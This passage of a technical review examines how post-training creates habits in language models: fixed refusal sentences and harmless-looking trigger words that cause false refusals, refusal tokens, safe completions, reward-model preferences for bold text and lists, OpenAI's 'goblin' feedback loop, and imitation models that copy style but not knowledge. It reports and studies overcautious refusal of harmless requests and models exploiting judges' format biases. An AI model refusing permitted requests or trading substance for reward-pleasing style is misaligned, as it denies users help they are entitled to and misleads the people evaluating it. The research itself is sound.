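The effect on other skills is less clear. Kim and Kim call the differences negligible, which is roughly true of the averages. But on the maths benchmark GSM8K, Qwen scored 69.2% with the rationale alone and 81.9% with the statement alone, while Gemma scored higher with the rationale alone (65.0%) than with the statement alone (58.2%). Removing the statement therefore doesn't seem to harm maths in general, but a developer would want to repeat the runs before relying on that.

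The mixture may also have contained far more refusals than it needed. One in five examples was about safety, whereas *Discern Truth from Falsehood* notes that about 5% is often enough for a model to respond safely to most harmful prompts. The false-refusal rates may therefore be higher than a developer would normally see, so the differences between versions are more informative than the rates themselves.

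### A polite opener has a similar effect

A neutral opening phrase can also make a model comply less often, so learning to say "I'm sorry, but I can't" too often seems to explain only part of the effect of fixed refusal sentences. Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of each rationale, with no refusal statement. Llama's compliance on XSTest fell from 0.71 to 0.44, close to the 0.39 it had with a real refusal first. The neutral phrase produced 71% to 84% of the refusal statement's effect in Llama, Mistral and Gemma, and 39% in Qwen.

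In the training data, a warning always followed the phrase, although the phrase itself has nothing to do with safety. The ordinary Alpaca replies apparently lacked the prefix, so it became a reliable sign of a cautious answer, much as "Okay" became a sign of a worked solution. When asked how to fix a cracked pipe, a model trained with the prefix thanked the user and recommended a plumber, while the rationale-only model gave instructions for using epoxy putty. Making a stock refusal friendlier may therefore leave most of the excessive caution in place.

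Varying the refusal statement helped only some models. Kim and Kim wrote 15 versions in different tones and paired them with the same rationales. Compliance on XSTest rose from 0.39 to 0.55 for Llama and from 0.49 to 0.63 for Mistral, but stayed at 0.44 for Gemma. Mistral's compliance with harmful requests in AdvBench also rose, from 0.01 to 0.10. All 15 versions open the refusal and mean the same thing, so a model can still learn them as a group.

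In another experiment, the researchers made five versions of the safety data, one for each of the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". In each version, only the 51 or so replies to prompts containing that word began with a refusal statement, and the rest had only a rationale. The researchers then tested the model trained on each version with 50 harmless questions per word.

Compliance on questions with the chosen word fell in all 20 combinations of word and model, by 6 to 28 percentage points. Llama's compliance on "shoot" questions fell from 0.88 to 0.72 when the statement accompanied "shoot", but stayed at 0.88 or above when the statement accompanied another word. The effect was less specific for "money" questions, where Llama's compliance fell from 0.60 to 0.36 when the statement accompanied "money" and to 0.42 when it accompanied any other word. The 20 falls are good causal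 evidence that a model can connect the statement to a word, but the "money" results show that the effect can also spread to words the statement did not accompany.

Two measurements inside the prompting and prediction process fit this explanation. The first is the entropy of the first token,

$$H_1=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

where *p*(*v*) is the probability the model gives to token *v*. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of one token and rises as it spreads probability over more of them. On harmful prompts, Llama's average was 0.04 with the statement first and 1.11 with the rationale alone. That is unsurprising, since nearly all the refusals in training began alike. But on XSTest, where the right reply is an answer, entropy also fell, from 0.84 to 0.25.

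For the second measurement, Kim and Kim blanked out one prompt token at a time to see which tokens most affected this entropy. They sorted the results for 79 XSTest prompts by hand. With rationale-only training, the most influential words were meaningful in 78 cases. With the statement first, they were meaningful in 7 cases and merely risky-looking in 48. The sorting involved some judgement, but a few borderline cases are unlikely to explain a difference this large.

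We would expect this from the loss, because even a poor cue such as the word "kill" helps the model predict an opener that every refusal shares. To predict a rationale that begins "Counterfeiting money is illegal", the model also has to use what the prompt asks for. If it starts a reply about balloons by discussing balloons, it can still answer the question.

### Harmless wording in harmful prompts

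Kim and Kim changed the replies, whereas *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines the prompts. A harmful request usually contains harmless parts. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video also includes the phrase "Can you help me" and a mention of creating a video, so a refusal in the training data follows those harmless cues too. Xue and colleagues call such cues refusal triggers.

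To extract them, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training prompt and keep everything else. A request to break into a filing cabinet became a request to open one legally. They kept a rewritten prompt only if GPT-4o was willing to answer it. They then trained models with the weighted loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\sum_i \ell(x_i^{h},y_i^{r})+(1-\alpha)\sum_j \ell(x_j^{b},y_j^{a})$$

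The first sum covers harmful prompts paired with refusals, the second covers harmless prompts paired with answers, and α sets the balance between them. When α is 1, the model learns only from refusals.

Before this training, a Llama 3 model refused 3.6% of the rewritten prompts. Afterwards it refused all of them when α was 1 and 71.4% when α was 0.2. When GPT-4o reworded the prompts to be less like the originals, the refusal rate at α = 0.2 fell to 45.4%. In a Llama 2 model, the ordinary prompts that triggered refusals produced internal states closer to those of the rewritten prompts. Both results suggest that false refusals spread to prompts that resemble the harmful training data.

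*Discern Truth from Falsehood* reports the same kind of spread during training. As models refused more of the harmful prompts, they also refused more of the harmless ones that resembled them. A small Qwen model's probability of giving a stock refusal reached about 10% in the early and middle stages, even for a plain request to describe how a hurricane forms. The model might still answer, but a change in wording or token sampling could trigger the refusal.

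Xue and colleagues' remedy was to use the rewritten prompts, with proper answers, as the harmless half of the training data. They compared 248 of these matched examples with about 22,000 generic ones from Alpaca. The results for the Llama 3 model were as follows:

| Test | Before safety training | With generic examples | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation (Koala), refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
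| School maths (GSM8K), refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database queries (SQL-1K), refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Difficult harmless look-alikes (OR-Bench), refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests (SORRY-Bench), not refused | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples greatly reduced false refusals but made the model somewhat less safe. Xue and colleagues write that refusals fell below their original level, but none of their supervised fine-tuning results show this. Making the harmless examples less similar to the harmful ones raised refusals in ordinary conversation to between 55% and 60% and lowered compliance with the harmful requests to about 4%.

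The generic baseline looks unusually poor, since the model refused nearly every school maths problem after training on 22,000 ordinary examples. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, a Llama 3 model trained on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals still complied with 79% of XSTest prompts and 59% of OR-Bench prompts. The models and settings differ, but a developer with a better baseline would probably gain less from matched data.

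That study also added answered look-alikes from XSTest to the training data. Compliance on OR-Bench rose from 34% to 53% for a Qwen model and stayed at 59% for Llama. These look-alikes were not specifically related to the harmful training prompts, which may be why they helped less consistently than Xue and colleagues' examples.

To reduce false refusals, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* adds a contrastive stage before any refusal training. This stage pushes apart the model's internal states for harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes, and ordinary safety training follows with the same refusals as before. The Qwen model then complied with 71% of OR-Bench prompts, and its safety score was almost unchanged at 94%. A judge preferred its replies to those of the ordinary safety-trained model only 45.8% of the time, so their quality may have suffered slightly. The gain shows that false refusals depend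 on how well the model can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, as well as on fixed wording.

Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which they list as a limitation of their study. This method would miss a refusal worded differently, counting it as a safety failure if the request was harmful and as a helpful answer if it was harmless. If matched training changed how the models phrase refusals as well as how often they refuse, some of the improvement and some of the loss of safety could be counting errors.

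### Reasons to keep a fixed sentence

As this counting problem shows, fixed refusals have the advantage of being easy to find. A developer can easily search a dataset or a day's conversations for a known sentence. Without one, even a specialised model can be unreliable at detecting refusals. Kim and Kim compared several automatic judges with people on the rationale-only model's replies to harmless prompts, using a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their strict judge scored 0.81 and their looser one 0.48. WildGuard, a widely used classifier, scored 0.60.

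Fixed refusals are also clear. When someone asked how to blow up a house, the rationale-only model began "It is highly illegal and dangerous" and never stated that it would not help. That response is obviously a refusal, but after a borderline request a user could mistake a warning for a poor attempt at an answer. After a plain "I can't help with that", the user knows to stop rephrasing the question or to look elsewhere.

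Consistency is a third possible benefit. In Kim and Kim's experiments, using 15 refusal statements instead of one raised compliance with AdvBench's harmful requests in three of the four models, though by only 2 points in Qwen and 5 in Gemma. A single sentence may be easier to learn than many. None of these benefits requires the sentence to come first, and moving it to the end kept harmful compliance at 0.04 or below in all four models.

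### Separating the decision from the wording

A developer can also keep refusals easy to check for without using a stock sentence. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training can be concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) deliberately placed the decision whether to refuse there, by adding one special token to the start of every refusal in the training data and another to the start of every ordinary answer. The model learns to produce the right token first and then write a matching reply.

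The software can read the probability of the refusal token before the model writes anything else. It produces the token only if

$$p(\text{refuse}\mid x)>T$$

where *x* is the prompt in its chat template and *T* is a threshold that the developer chooses. Raising *T* makes refusals rarer, with no further training. Normally a developer would have to change the share of refusals in the data and train again.

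Jain and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model on general conversations and CoCoNot, the dataset that led Tülu 3 to deny true inventions. CoCoNot has about 10,000 refusals and only 1,000 contrast examples, which look similar but should be answered. When the training data included both kinds, adding the special tokens reduced false refusals on the contrast questions from 18.2% to 13.3%. It also raised the F1 score for refusals from 0.918 to 0.940, a measure that accounts for both missed and mistaken refusals.

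The contrast examples had a larger effect than the special tokens. When trained without contrast examples, the model refused 31.8% of the contrast questions without the tokens and 32.9% with them. In a separate experiment, Jain and colleagues trained a model to refuse questions about events after its training data ended. With 2,000 such refusals and no contrast examples, it also began to refuse about 15% of ordinary trivia questions. Adding 2,000 answerable questions about dated events prevented this. Like Xue and colleagues, they found that the model needed examples of both questions to refuse and similar questions to answer.

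The tokens made decisions more consistent as well. Jain and colleagues sampled five replies to each of 1,379 questions. With the tokens, the model either refused all five times or answered all five times on 87% of questions, compared with 81% without them. In about 5% of cases, however, a judge classified the reply as the opposite of what its token indicated. In these cases, the model often disclaimed having opinions and then gave the scientific consensus, which is partly a refusal and partly an answer.

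A developer can use separate tokens for different kinds of refusal. Jain and colleagues lowered the threshold for two of five categories, and refusals in those categories rose by 5 and 8 percentage points, with almost no change on the contrast questions. Lowering the threshold of a single shared token raised false refusals to 22.8%. Changing a threshold can't correct a token that the model has learned to connect with the wrong cues.

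### From refusals to safe completions

With GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI moved away from training models to judge a prompt and then either comply fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the change. In one example from the paper, o3, an earlier OpenAI model, answered a question about fireworks in full but refused a more suspiciously worded question that asked for the same information.

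The new method starts with different demonstrations. OpenAI gives a reasoning model the safety policy along with each prompt, records its reasoning and reply, and removes the policy from the training example. A judge model filters out unsafe replies. The demonstrations show three ways to respond:

- a direct answer to a harmless request
- a general, non-operational answer when details could be dangerous
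- a refusal with a brief reason and constructive alternatives when even a partial answer would be unsafe

Reinforcement learning then gives each reply the reward

$$r=h\cdot s$$

where *h* measures helpfulness and *s* measures compliance with the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bare refusal scores 0.2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. Its reward is 0.2. A refusal that explains itself and suggests a safe alternative might score 0.6 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.6. A fully helpful but clearly unsafe answer gets 1 × 0 = 0. The product favours the explained refusal over the bare one, which a reward for refusing correctly would not do.

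Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT to compare the two methods in a pair of models that differed only in their safety training. The new method improved safety on requests that could serve either good or bad purposes and left it about the same on openly malicious ones. It also made safe replies more helpful. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter account by the same team, adds that the remaining unsafe replies were less severe. This controlled comparison is stronger evidence than OpenAI's comparison of o3 with GPT-5, because those two models differ in many ways. But the new method changed the policy, the demonstrations and the reward together, so the controlled comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stock refusal sentences.

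Refusal sentences also remain in use. If a user states a clear intention to cause harm, the policy calls for a courteous refusal, even when the information would otherwise be allowed. GPT-5's sample reply to the fireworks question begins "Sorry—I can't help with", then explains why and offers alternatives. *ALTSTEER* (2026) similarly aims to make refusals more constructive without changing which requests the model refuses.

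In three of the four models Kim and Kim tested, the form that caused the most false refusals was a statement followed by a rationale. OpenAI's demonstrations alone could have the same effect, but the reward used later in training counteracts it by scoring needless refusals poorly for helpfulness.

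## Do later training and larger models remove the habit?

Many of the habits described so far begin in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers usually train a model further before releasing it, and many widely used models are far larger than the ones in these experiments. So far, neither later training nor larger size has reliably removed these habits, and later training sometimes makes them stronger.

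### Tülu 3 after each stage

The Allen Institute for AI released copies of Tülu 3 from the end of each stage of its post-training, which were SFT, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training, and finally reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program finds correct. Murray and colleagues used these copies to follow individual habits. They added the feature that triggers a habit to ordinary prompts and measured how much more often the habit appeared. For the short answers in Malay, for example, they translated simple English questions into Malay and compared how many short answers each version got.

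Murray and colleagues give results by training stage for three habits of the 8-billion-parameter model: leaving out the opener "Sure, here is the code" after "Write a Python function", giving short answers in Malay and Indonesian, and using a particular kind of maths solution when a question has a long, elaborate framing. DPO and RLVR strengthened some habits and weakened others. The researchers found no rule that predicted which, but in general the habits did not disappear.

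LaTeX in a problem still made Tülu 3 more likely to use sympy after RLVR, even though this stage rewarded correct maths answers and so should have discouraged the made-up sympy results.

These results probably understate how often later training removes a habit. Murray and colleagues started from odd behaviour in the finished model, so a habit that DPO had erased would not be on their list.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared stock openers in replies from Tülu 3 and the similarly sized Olmo 3 to 263 open-ended prompts. A language model marked whether each reply began with a formula such as "Sure!" or "That's a great question". The two models' use of openers began to differ during SFT and differed more by the end of RLVR, while the content of their replies became more alike. The average distance between replies, on a common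 measure of meaning, fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.164 after RLVR. The growing difference in openers doesn't show whether either model used them more, since one may have dropped them while the other kept them.

### Why preference training can leave an opener alone

The DPO loss helps explain why a habit can survive. For a prompt *x*, a preferred reply *a*ʷ and a rejected reply *a*ˡ, DPO lowers

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^w\mid x)}{\pi_0(a^w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^l\mid x)}{\pi_0(a^l\mid x)}\right)$$

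Here π₀ is the model before this stage, β is a constant, and σ turns any number into a probability. The logarithm of a reply's probability is a sum over its tokens. If both replies begin with "Certainly!", the word adds the same amount to both terms, which cancels, so the pair does not directly make the opener more or less likely.

A strong habit also makes useful pairs rare. Suppose a model opens 95% of its replies with "Certainly!" and the developer samples two replies to each prompt. Only 9.5% of the pairs (2 × 0.95 × 0.05) will have one reply with the opener and one without. Including replies from other models would produce more of these pairs, but the effect on the habit would still depend on which replies the judge preferred.

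RLVR has a similar limitation. It consistently reinforces an opener only if replies that use it are correct more often than replies that don't. That can explain why "Okay" became more common in Olmo's maths solutions, but RLVR doesn't consistently make a polite phrase more or less common if the phrase has no effect on the answer.

### How reward models come to favour format

A developer can first train a reward model to predict which of two replies a judge would prefer, rather than training the language model directly on pairs. The reward model gives each reply a score *r*, and training lowers −log σ(*r*(*a*ʷ) − *r*(*a*ˡ)). Suppose replies with bold text win 60% of comparisons against otherwise equal replies without it. The loss is then lowest when bold text adds ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, to the score.

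Reinforcement learning can turn this small bonus into a strong habit. SFT trains a model to use a phrase as often as the data do, while reinforcement learning trains it to get higher scores. Developers usually add a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. At the theoretical optimum, a bonus of *b* multiplies the odds of using the feature by *e*^(*b*/β). If β is 0.1, a bonus of 0.41 multiplies the odds by about 58. A model that used bold text in 20% of its replies would then use it in about 94%, although judges preferred it only 60% of the time. Real training may stop well before this point.

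*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) measured such preferences in GPT-4 Turbo and six open models that score or compare replies. For each feature, the researchers collected 200 replies that had it and made a copy of each with only that feature removed. An unbiased judge would prefer the original about 50% of the time. The table shows how often each judge preferred it, with ties counted as half.

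| Judge | Bold text | Lists | Affirmative wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 88.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 85.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 59.5% |
| Pairwise model (Llama 3) | 97.0% | 93.5% | 47.8% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 30.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 28.5% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 37.5% | 50.0% | 21.0% |

The judges disagreed sharply about affirmative wording, the feature closest to a stock opener. The same preference training could therefore strengthen "Certainly!" with one judge and weaken it with another. That might be why Tülu 3's habits moved in both directions, although nobody has tested this.

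These judges are now old, but how they acquired their preferences is still relevant. Zhang and colleagues found that two of the open models had biases that matched their training data. Human voters on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' replies, also tended to prefer bold text, lists and an affirmative tone, though typically less strongly than GPT-4.

Zhang and colleagues then tested how little data it takes to create a bias. They removed every example with lists from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. The model scored replies with lists higher 51% of the time. Adding pairs in which the reply with a list always won, equal to 0.7% of the data, raised that figure to 77.5%. A similar amount of data favoring bold text raised the figure for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

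A few hundred pairs had such a large effect partly because nothing in the dataset contradicted them. Tülu 3 learned to deny true inventions from about 250 examples for much the same reason. In a real dataset, some replies with lists would be rejected, so the same number of biased pairs would probably have less effect.

The biases carried over into the models trained with these scores. Llama 3 already used a lot of bold text and lists, and DPO increased both, even with the reward model whose training data contained neither. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly sampled new replies from the model during training and scored them. After 20,000 prompts, the model's bias was about as strong as after ordinary DPO on 60,000, and the bias kept growing. Fresh samples give the model more chances to learn whatever the reward model overvalues.

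### SFT and preference training with planted patterns

Another way to compare training methods is to plant a misleading pattern in the training data and measure the damage. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) did this in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* with SFT, DPO and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from individual replies marked good or bad. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine kinds of data, with the pattern in either 10% or 90% of the examples.

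Some patterns added an irrelevant word or date to every correct reply. Others limited the correct replies to a narrow range, such as maths answers from 1 to 5. The table shows accuracy on broader tests, averaged over the three model sizes, with 10% and 90% of the data affected.

| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, irrelevant word | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
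| Maths, answers only from 1 to 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Questions on a passage, irrelevant word | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
| Questions on a passage, irrelevant date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Questions on a passage, answer always late in the text | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Questions on a passage, reply always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
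| Instructions, three-word vocabulary | 38.5% → 32.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.4% → 39.9% |
| Instructions, word limit and fixed last word | 0% → 0% | 3.9% → 4.2% | 0.1% → 0.2% |
| Instructions, banned word and fixed last word | 0% → 0% | 11.9% → 13.3% | 0.2% → 0.6% |

The irrelevant words made almost no difference to accuracy, whichever method the researchers used. But the researchers did not measure how often the models used the planted word, so the models may have learned the habit completely. Accuracy fell much further when a fixed reply replaced the answer. It dropped to 10.8% after SFT on data in which 90% of the examples taught the model to reply "no answer".

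Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference methods hold up better in maths and SFT does better on questions about a passage. Lighter training may explain at least part of DPO's stability. SFT made three passes over the data at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, while DPO made one pass at 3 × 10⁻⁶. On questions about a passage, DPO's accuracy stayed between 30.1% and 31.1% in seven of the eight conditions, so it may hardly have changed the models. The published results don't include scores from before this training, which would help settle the question.

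The study also applied each of the three methods separately to a model that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, so it doesn't show whether DPO can remove a habit that SFT has just taught.

### Larger models

Tülu 3 comes in sizes of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same SFT data and with similar later training. Murray and colleagues measured the Python and Malay habits at each size, along with a maths solution format that appears when the question gives a character a backstory. All three sizes clearly showed the habits. The smallest model was the most consistently affected, but the effects didn't shrink steadily with size.

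Size didn't protect the Llama models from the "no answer" data either. When Shuieh and colleagues increased the share of affected examples from 10% to 90%, the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy after SFT fell from 47.2% to 7.0%, and the 3-billion-parameter model's fell from 44.2% to 12.2%. With DPO, the larger model's accuracy fell only from 34.8% to 33.3%. A larger model can learn its training data better, including a bad rule that covers nearly every example.

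Other evidence suggests that style depends more on how a developer trains a model than on its size. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish replies from four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 7 to 72 billion parameters. When comparing two sizes, the classifiers were right 63.1% to 85.5% of the time, depending on the pair, compared with 50% for guessing. For models of similar size from different developers, they were right at least 96.1% of the time.

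### Goblins in GPT-5

A case at OpenAI, involving words rather than openers, shows how a habit can begin in reinforcement learning and then enter the data for SFT. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%. The words mostly appeared in metaphors and looked harmless at first, but they became more common with GPT-5.4.

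The company traced them to "Nerdy", an optional personality with instructions to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy reply therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as other replies did. The instruction to be playful could explain some of this difference.

OpenAI then compared replies to the same tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, replies with these words scored higher on the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of these words rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions.

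OpenAI describes the result as a feedback loop:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded replies contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses the word more often in the replies it writes during training.
4. Some of those replies become SFT data.
5. Training on them makes the word more likely still.

A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", and unusually many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them in Codex, its coding tool.

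The evidence that the reward contributed is quite strong, because the comparison held the task fixed. The evidence that the SFT step contributed is weaker. The words were in the data and the next model overused them, but OpenAI does not describe training a version without those examples. It also gives no starting rate for the 175% rise, so the word may still have been rare after the increase.

An opener could spread through the same loop, perhaps more easily, because "Great question!" fits at the start of almost any reply, while a goblin metaphor fits only in some places.

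### From one model to the next

The loop can also connect different companies' models, because one company's model can write another's training data. In Sun and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B base model took on the style of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B or Google's Gemma 2 9B, depending on which had written its training replies.

A student model can learn more than stock phrases from its teacher. When Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase replies from five chat assistants, a classifier trained on the paraphrases still identified the source 91.4% of the time. With one-paragraph summaries, accuracy was 58.1%, compared with 20% for guessing. A developer who rewrites a teacher's replies may therefore remove its stock openers but keep much of its characteristic content.

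Sun and colleagues also looked for shared style among six released models. They trained a classifier on replies from five of them and used it to match the sixth model's replies to one of those five. The classifier attributed 82.8% of replies from xAI's Grok-2 to ChatGPT, and 76.0% of DeepSeek-V3's to Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained on a substantial amount of model-written text. Because the classifier had to choose one of the five, these figures show which model was the closest match but do not prove that anyone copied. Similar training data or similar preferences among judges could have the same effect.

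### Stock openers in 2026

Qiu and colleagues found that models had become less alike in their openers, whereas they might have all come to use the same ones if developers had copied one another's data and nothing else had changed. The researchers collected at least 30 replies from each of 18 models to each of 279 open-ended prompts and checked which replies began with a formulaic opener. Two replies from the same model to the same prompt differed on this 6.8% of the time. Replies from two different models differed 32.4% of the time, almost as often as replies picked at random from all models and prompts (35.7%).

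If a model uses an opener with probability *p*, the probability that only one of two replies uses it is 2*p*(1 − *p*). A value of 6.8% corresponds to a *p* of about 3.5% or 96.5%. These are averages, but they suggest that for a given prompt, a model usually uses a stock opener either almost always or almost never. For the random pairs, the same formula gives about 23% or 77% as the share of all replies with a stock opener, but the published distances don't show which is correct.

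The researchers compared one model a year from each of five families, from 2024 to 2026. The difference between families in their use of openers grew by 85.1%, and the difference in closing formulas by 169.0%. Most of the measures that changed significantly showed each model's own replies becoming more alike. So stock openers had not disappeared by 2026. Some developers may have trained them out while others kept or strengthened them, but the models also differed in size and design, so the comparison cannot establish a cause.

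The measure also leaves out some repetition. It records whether a reply has a formulaic opener but not which one, so "Sure!" and "Great question!" count as the same. It may miss replies that open the same way in different words. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, language models tended to begin by paraphrasing what a distressed person had written and validating their feelings. Most of the 18 models are small. Qiu and colleagues left out larger commercial systems because of the cost of sampling so many replies, and note that these may behave differently.

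## Can polished wording hide missing competence?

A model trained on another model's replies quickly learns to imitate their style, but its knowledge and skills may improve far less. People who judge by style may not notice.

### Copies of ChatGPT in 2023

In early 2023, several open models trained on ChatGPT's replies seemed to have almost caught up with it. The developers of one, Vicuna, put its quality at 90% of ChatGPT's. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) built their own imitation models to test whether the resemblance was more than superficial.

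The researchers fine-tuned base models with 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. They also made a narrow dataset of about 6,000 short factual questions in the style of the Natural Questions benchmark, with ChatGPT's answers.

About 70 crowdworkers compared the imitation models' replies with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which. They rated roughly 70% of the imitations as equal to ChatGPT's replies or better. But extra imitation data soon stopped improving these ratings, and it didn't raise scores on tests of general knowledge, factual recall or coding. On Natural Questions, the broad data lowered the scores:

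| Training data | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so training on the narrow data closed 7 of the 11 points between the larger base model and ChatGPT. The models could learn from ChatGPT's answers when the training data covered the kind of question on the test.

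ChatGPT's style carried over almost completely to the imitation model. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitation model did the same 81% of the time, compared with 13% for the base model and 83% for a second reply from ChatGPT. GPT-4 rated 98% of the imitation model's replies as authoritative in tone, compared with 57% of the base model's. When asked about two reinforcement-learning methods, an imitation model followed ChatGPT's structure of an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the content was completely wrong.

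Crowdworkers without specialist knowledge could easily miss errors like these. Gudibande and colleagues left out coding prompts because the workers couldn't check them reliably. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends as the workers' ratings.

Natural Questions gives credit only for an exact match, so a correct answer inside a chatty sentence may count as wrong. Models learned to give long replies from the conversations and answers of a few words from the narrow data, so format may account for some of the fall to 15 and some of the rise to 27. Format is less likely to explain the flat coding results, because that test runs the code.

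Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open models needed better base models much more than extra imitation data. Later results from distillation (training one model on another's output) are more encouraging. Hu, Lu and colleagues, in *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, report notable gains in reasoning from fewer than 920 examples. Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 18,000 worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The trained model solved 16 of the 30 competition problems in AIME 2024, up from 5 before training.

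Base models had improved a lot by then, which fits the 2023 conclusion. The data had also changed, from chat logs to long worked solutions with checked answers. The pessimism about imitation was wrong about reasoning, at least for a capable base model, but it has held up better for facts the base model lacks.

### Learning the answer format

A model can also gain a lot on a benchmark just by learning which answers the test accepts. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, trained a 770-million-parameter model on 756 tasks from the Super-Natural Instructions collection and tested it on 119 others. Each task came with a written definition and worked examples. Kung and Peng altered these in two separate experiments:

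- **Simplified definitions** listed only the permitted labels for classification tasks, and gave no definition at all for most other tasks.
- **Misleading examples** had inputs and outputs in the right format, but the outputs were wrong.

Models trained with simplified definitions scored almost as well as models trained with the originals. Misleading examples worked almost as well as correct ones when each task had up to 50 training items. With 200 items, the correct examples were slightly better.

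Before training, the model gave exactly the right answer on 12.8% of classification items. One training item per task raised this to 43%, about the same as the 42.6% scored by a program that picked a permitted label at random. This training also raised the share of replies in a permitted format from 27% to 97%, which is enough to explain the whole gain. With 200 items per task, accuracy reached 52%, so the additional data taught the model something beyond format.

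The models in Kung and Peng's experiments could evidently do without one kind of instruction, but that doesn't mean they ignored instructions altogether. Each experiment left another source of information in place. When Kung and Peng simplified the definition, two examples still showed what the task was. When they used misleading examples, they kept the definition. The training items also always had correct answers.

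A later test on Alpaca, a model trained on replies from an OpenAI model, supports the same conclusion. When Kung and Peng simplified the definitions only at test time, Alpaca's score on tasks that required written answers fell from 44.4 to 34.8, so it had been using the definitions. None of the models had more than 7 billion parameters, so the random guesser is probably a more lasting contribution than the results on these models.

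### Solutions that look like reasoning

Lippmann and Yang studied style in a harder setting, the long worked solutions that reasoning models write. In 17,000 successful solutions, they found four common stages: restating the problem, exploring approaches, checking, and combining the results. Stock phrases such as "Wait", "Let me check", "What if" and "Now I see how" marked the moves between stages. About 96% of the solutions used at least three of the four kinds of phrase. Student models readily copy such habits. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 used connectives and human-sounding words in much the same proportions as R1.

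Lippmann and Yang then asked GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, to write solutions with these stages and phrases. They kept only solutions with correct answers, and used as many from GPT-4o as from R1. For a third dataset, they altered the GPT-4o solutions to lead to wrong answers. A fourth had R1's questions and answers with no working. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 after training on each dataset.

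| Training data | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 8B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 52.8% | 76.8% |
| Answers only | 40.6% | 56.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o solutions, wrong answers | 48.2% | 62.8% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4o solutions, correct answers | 64.2% | 77.0% | 83.4% |
| R1 solutions | 68.4% | 78.2% | 89.0% |

The two smaller models learned almost as much from GPT-4o's imitations as from R1's own solutions. The version with wrong answers produced 41% to 52% of the gain from the correct version.

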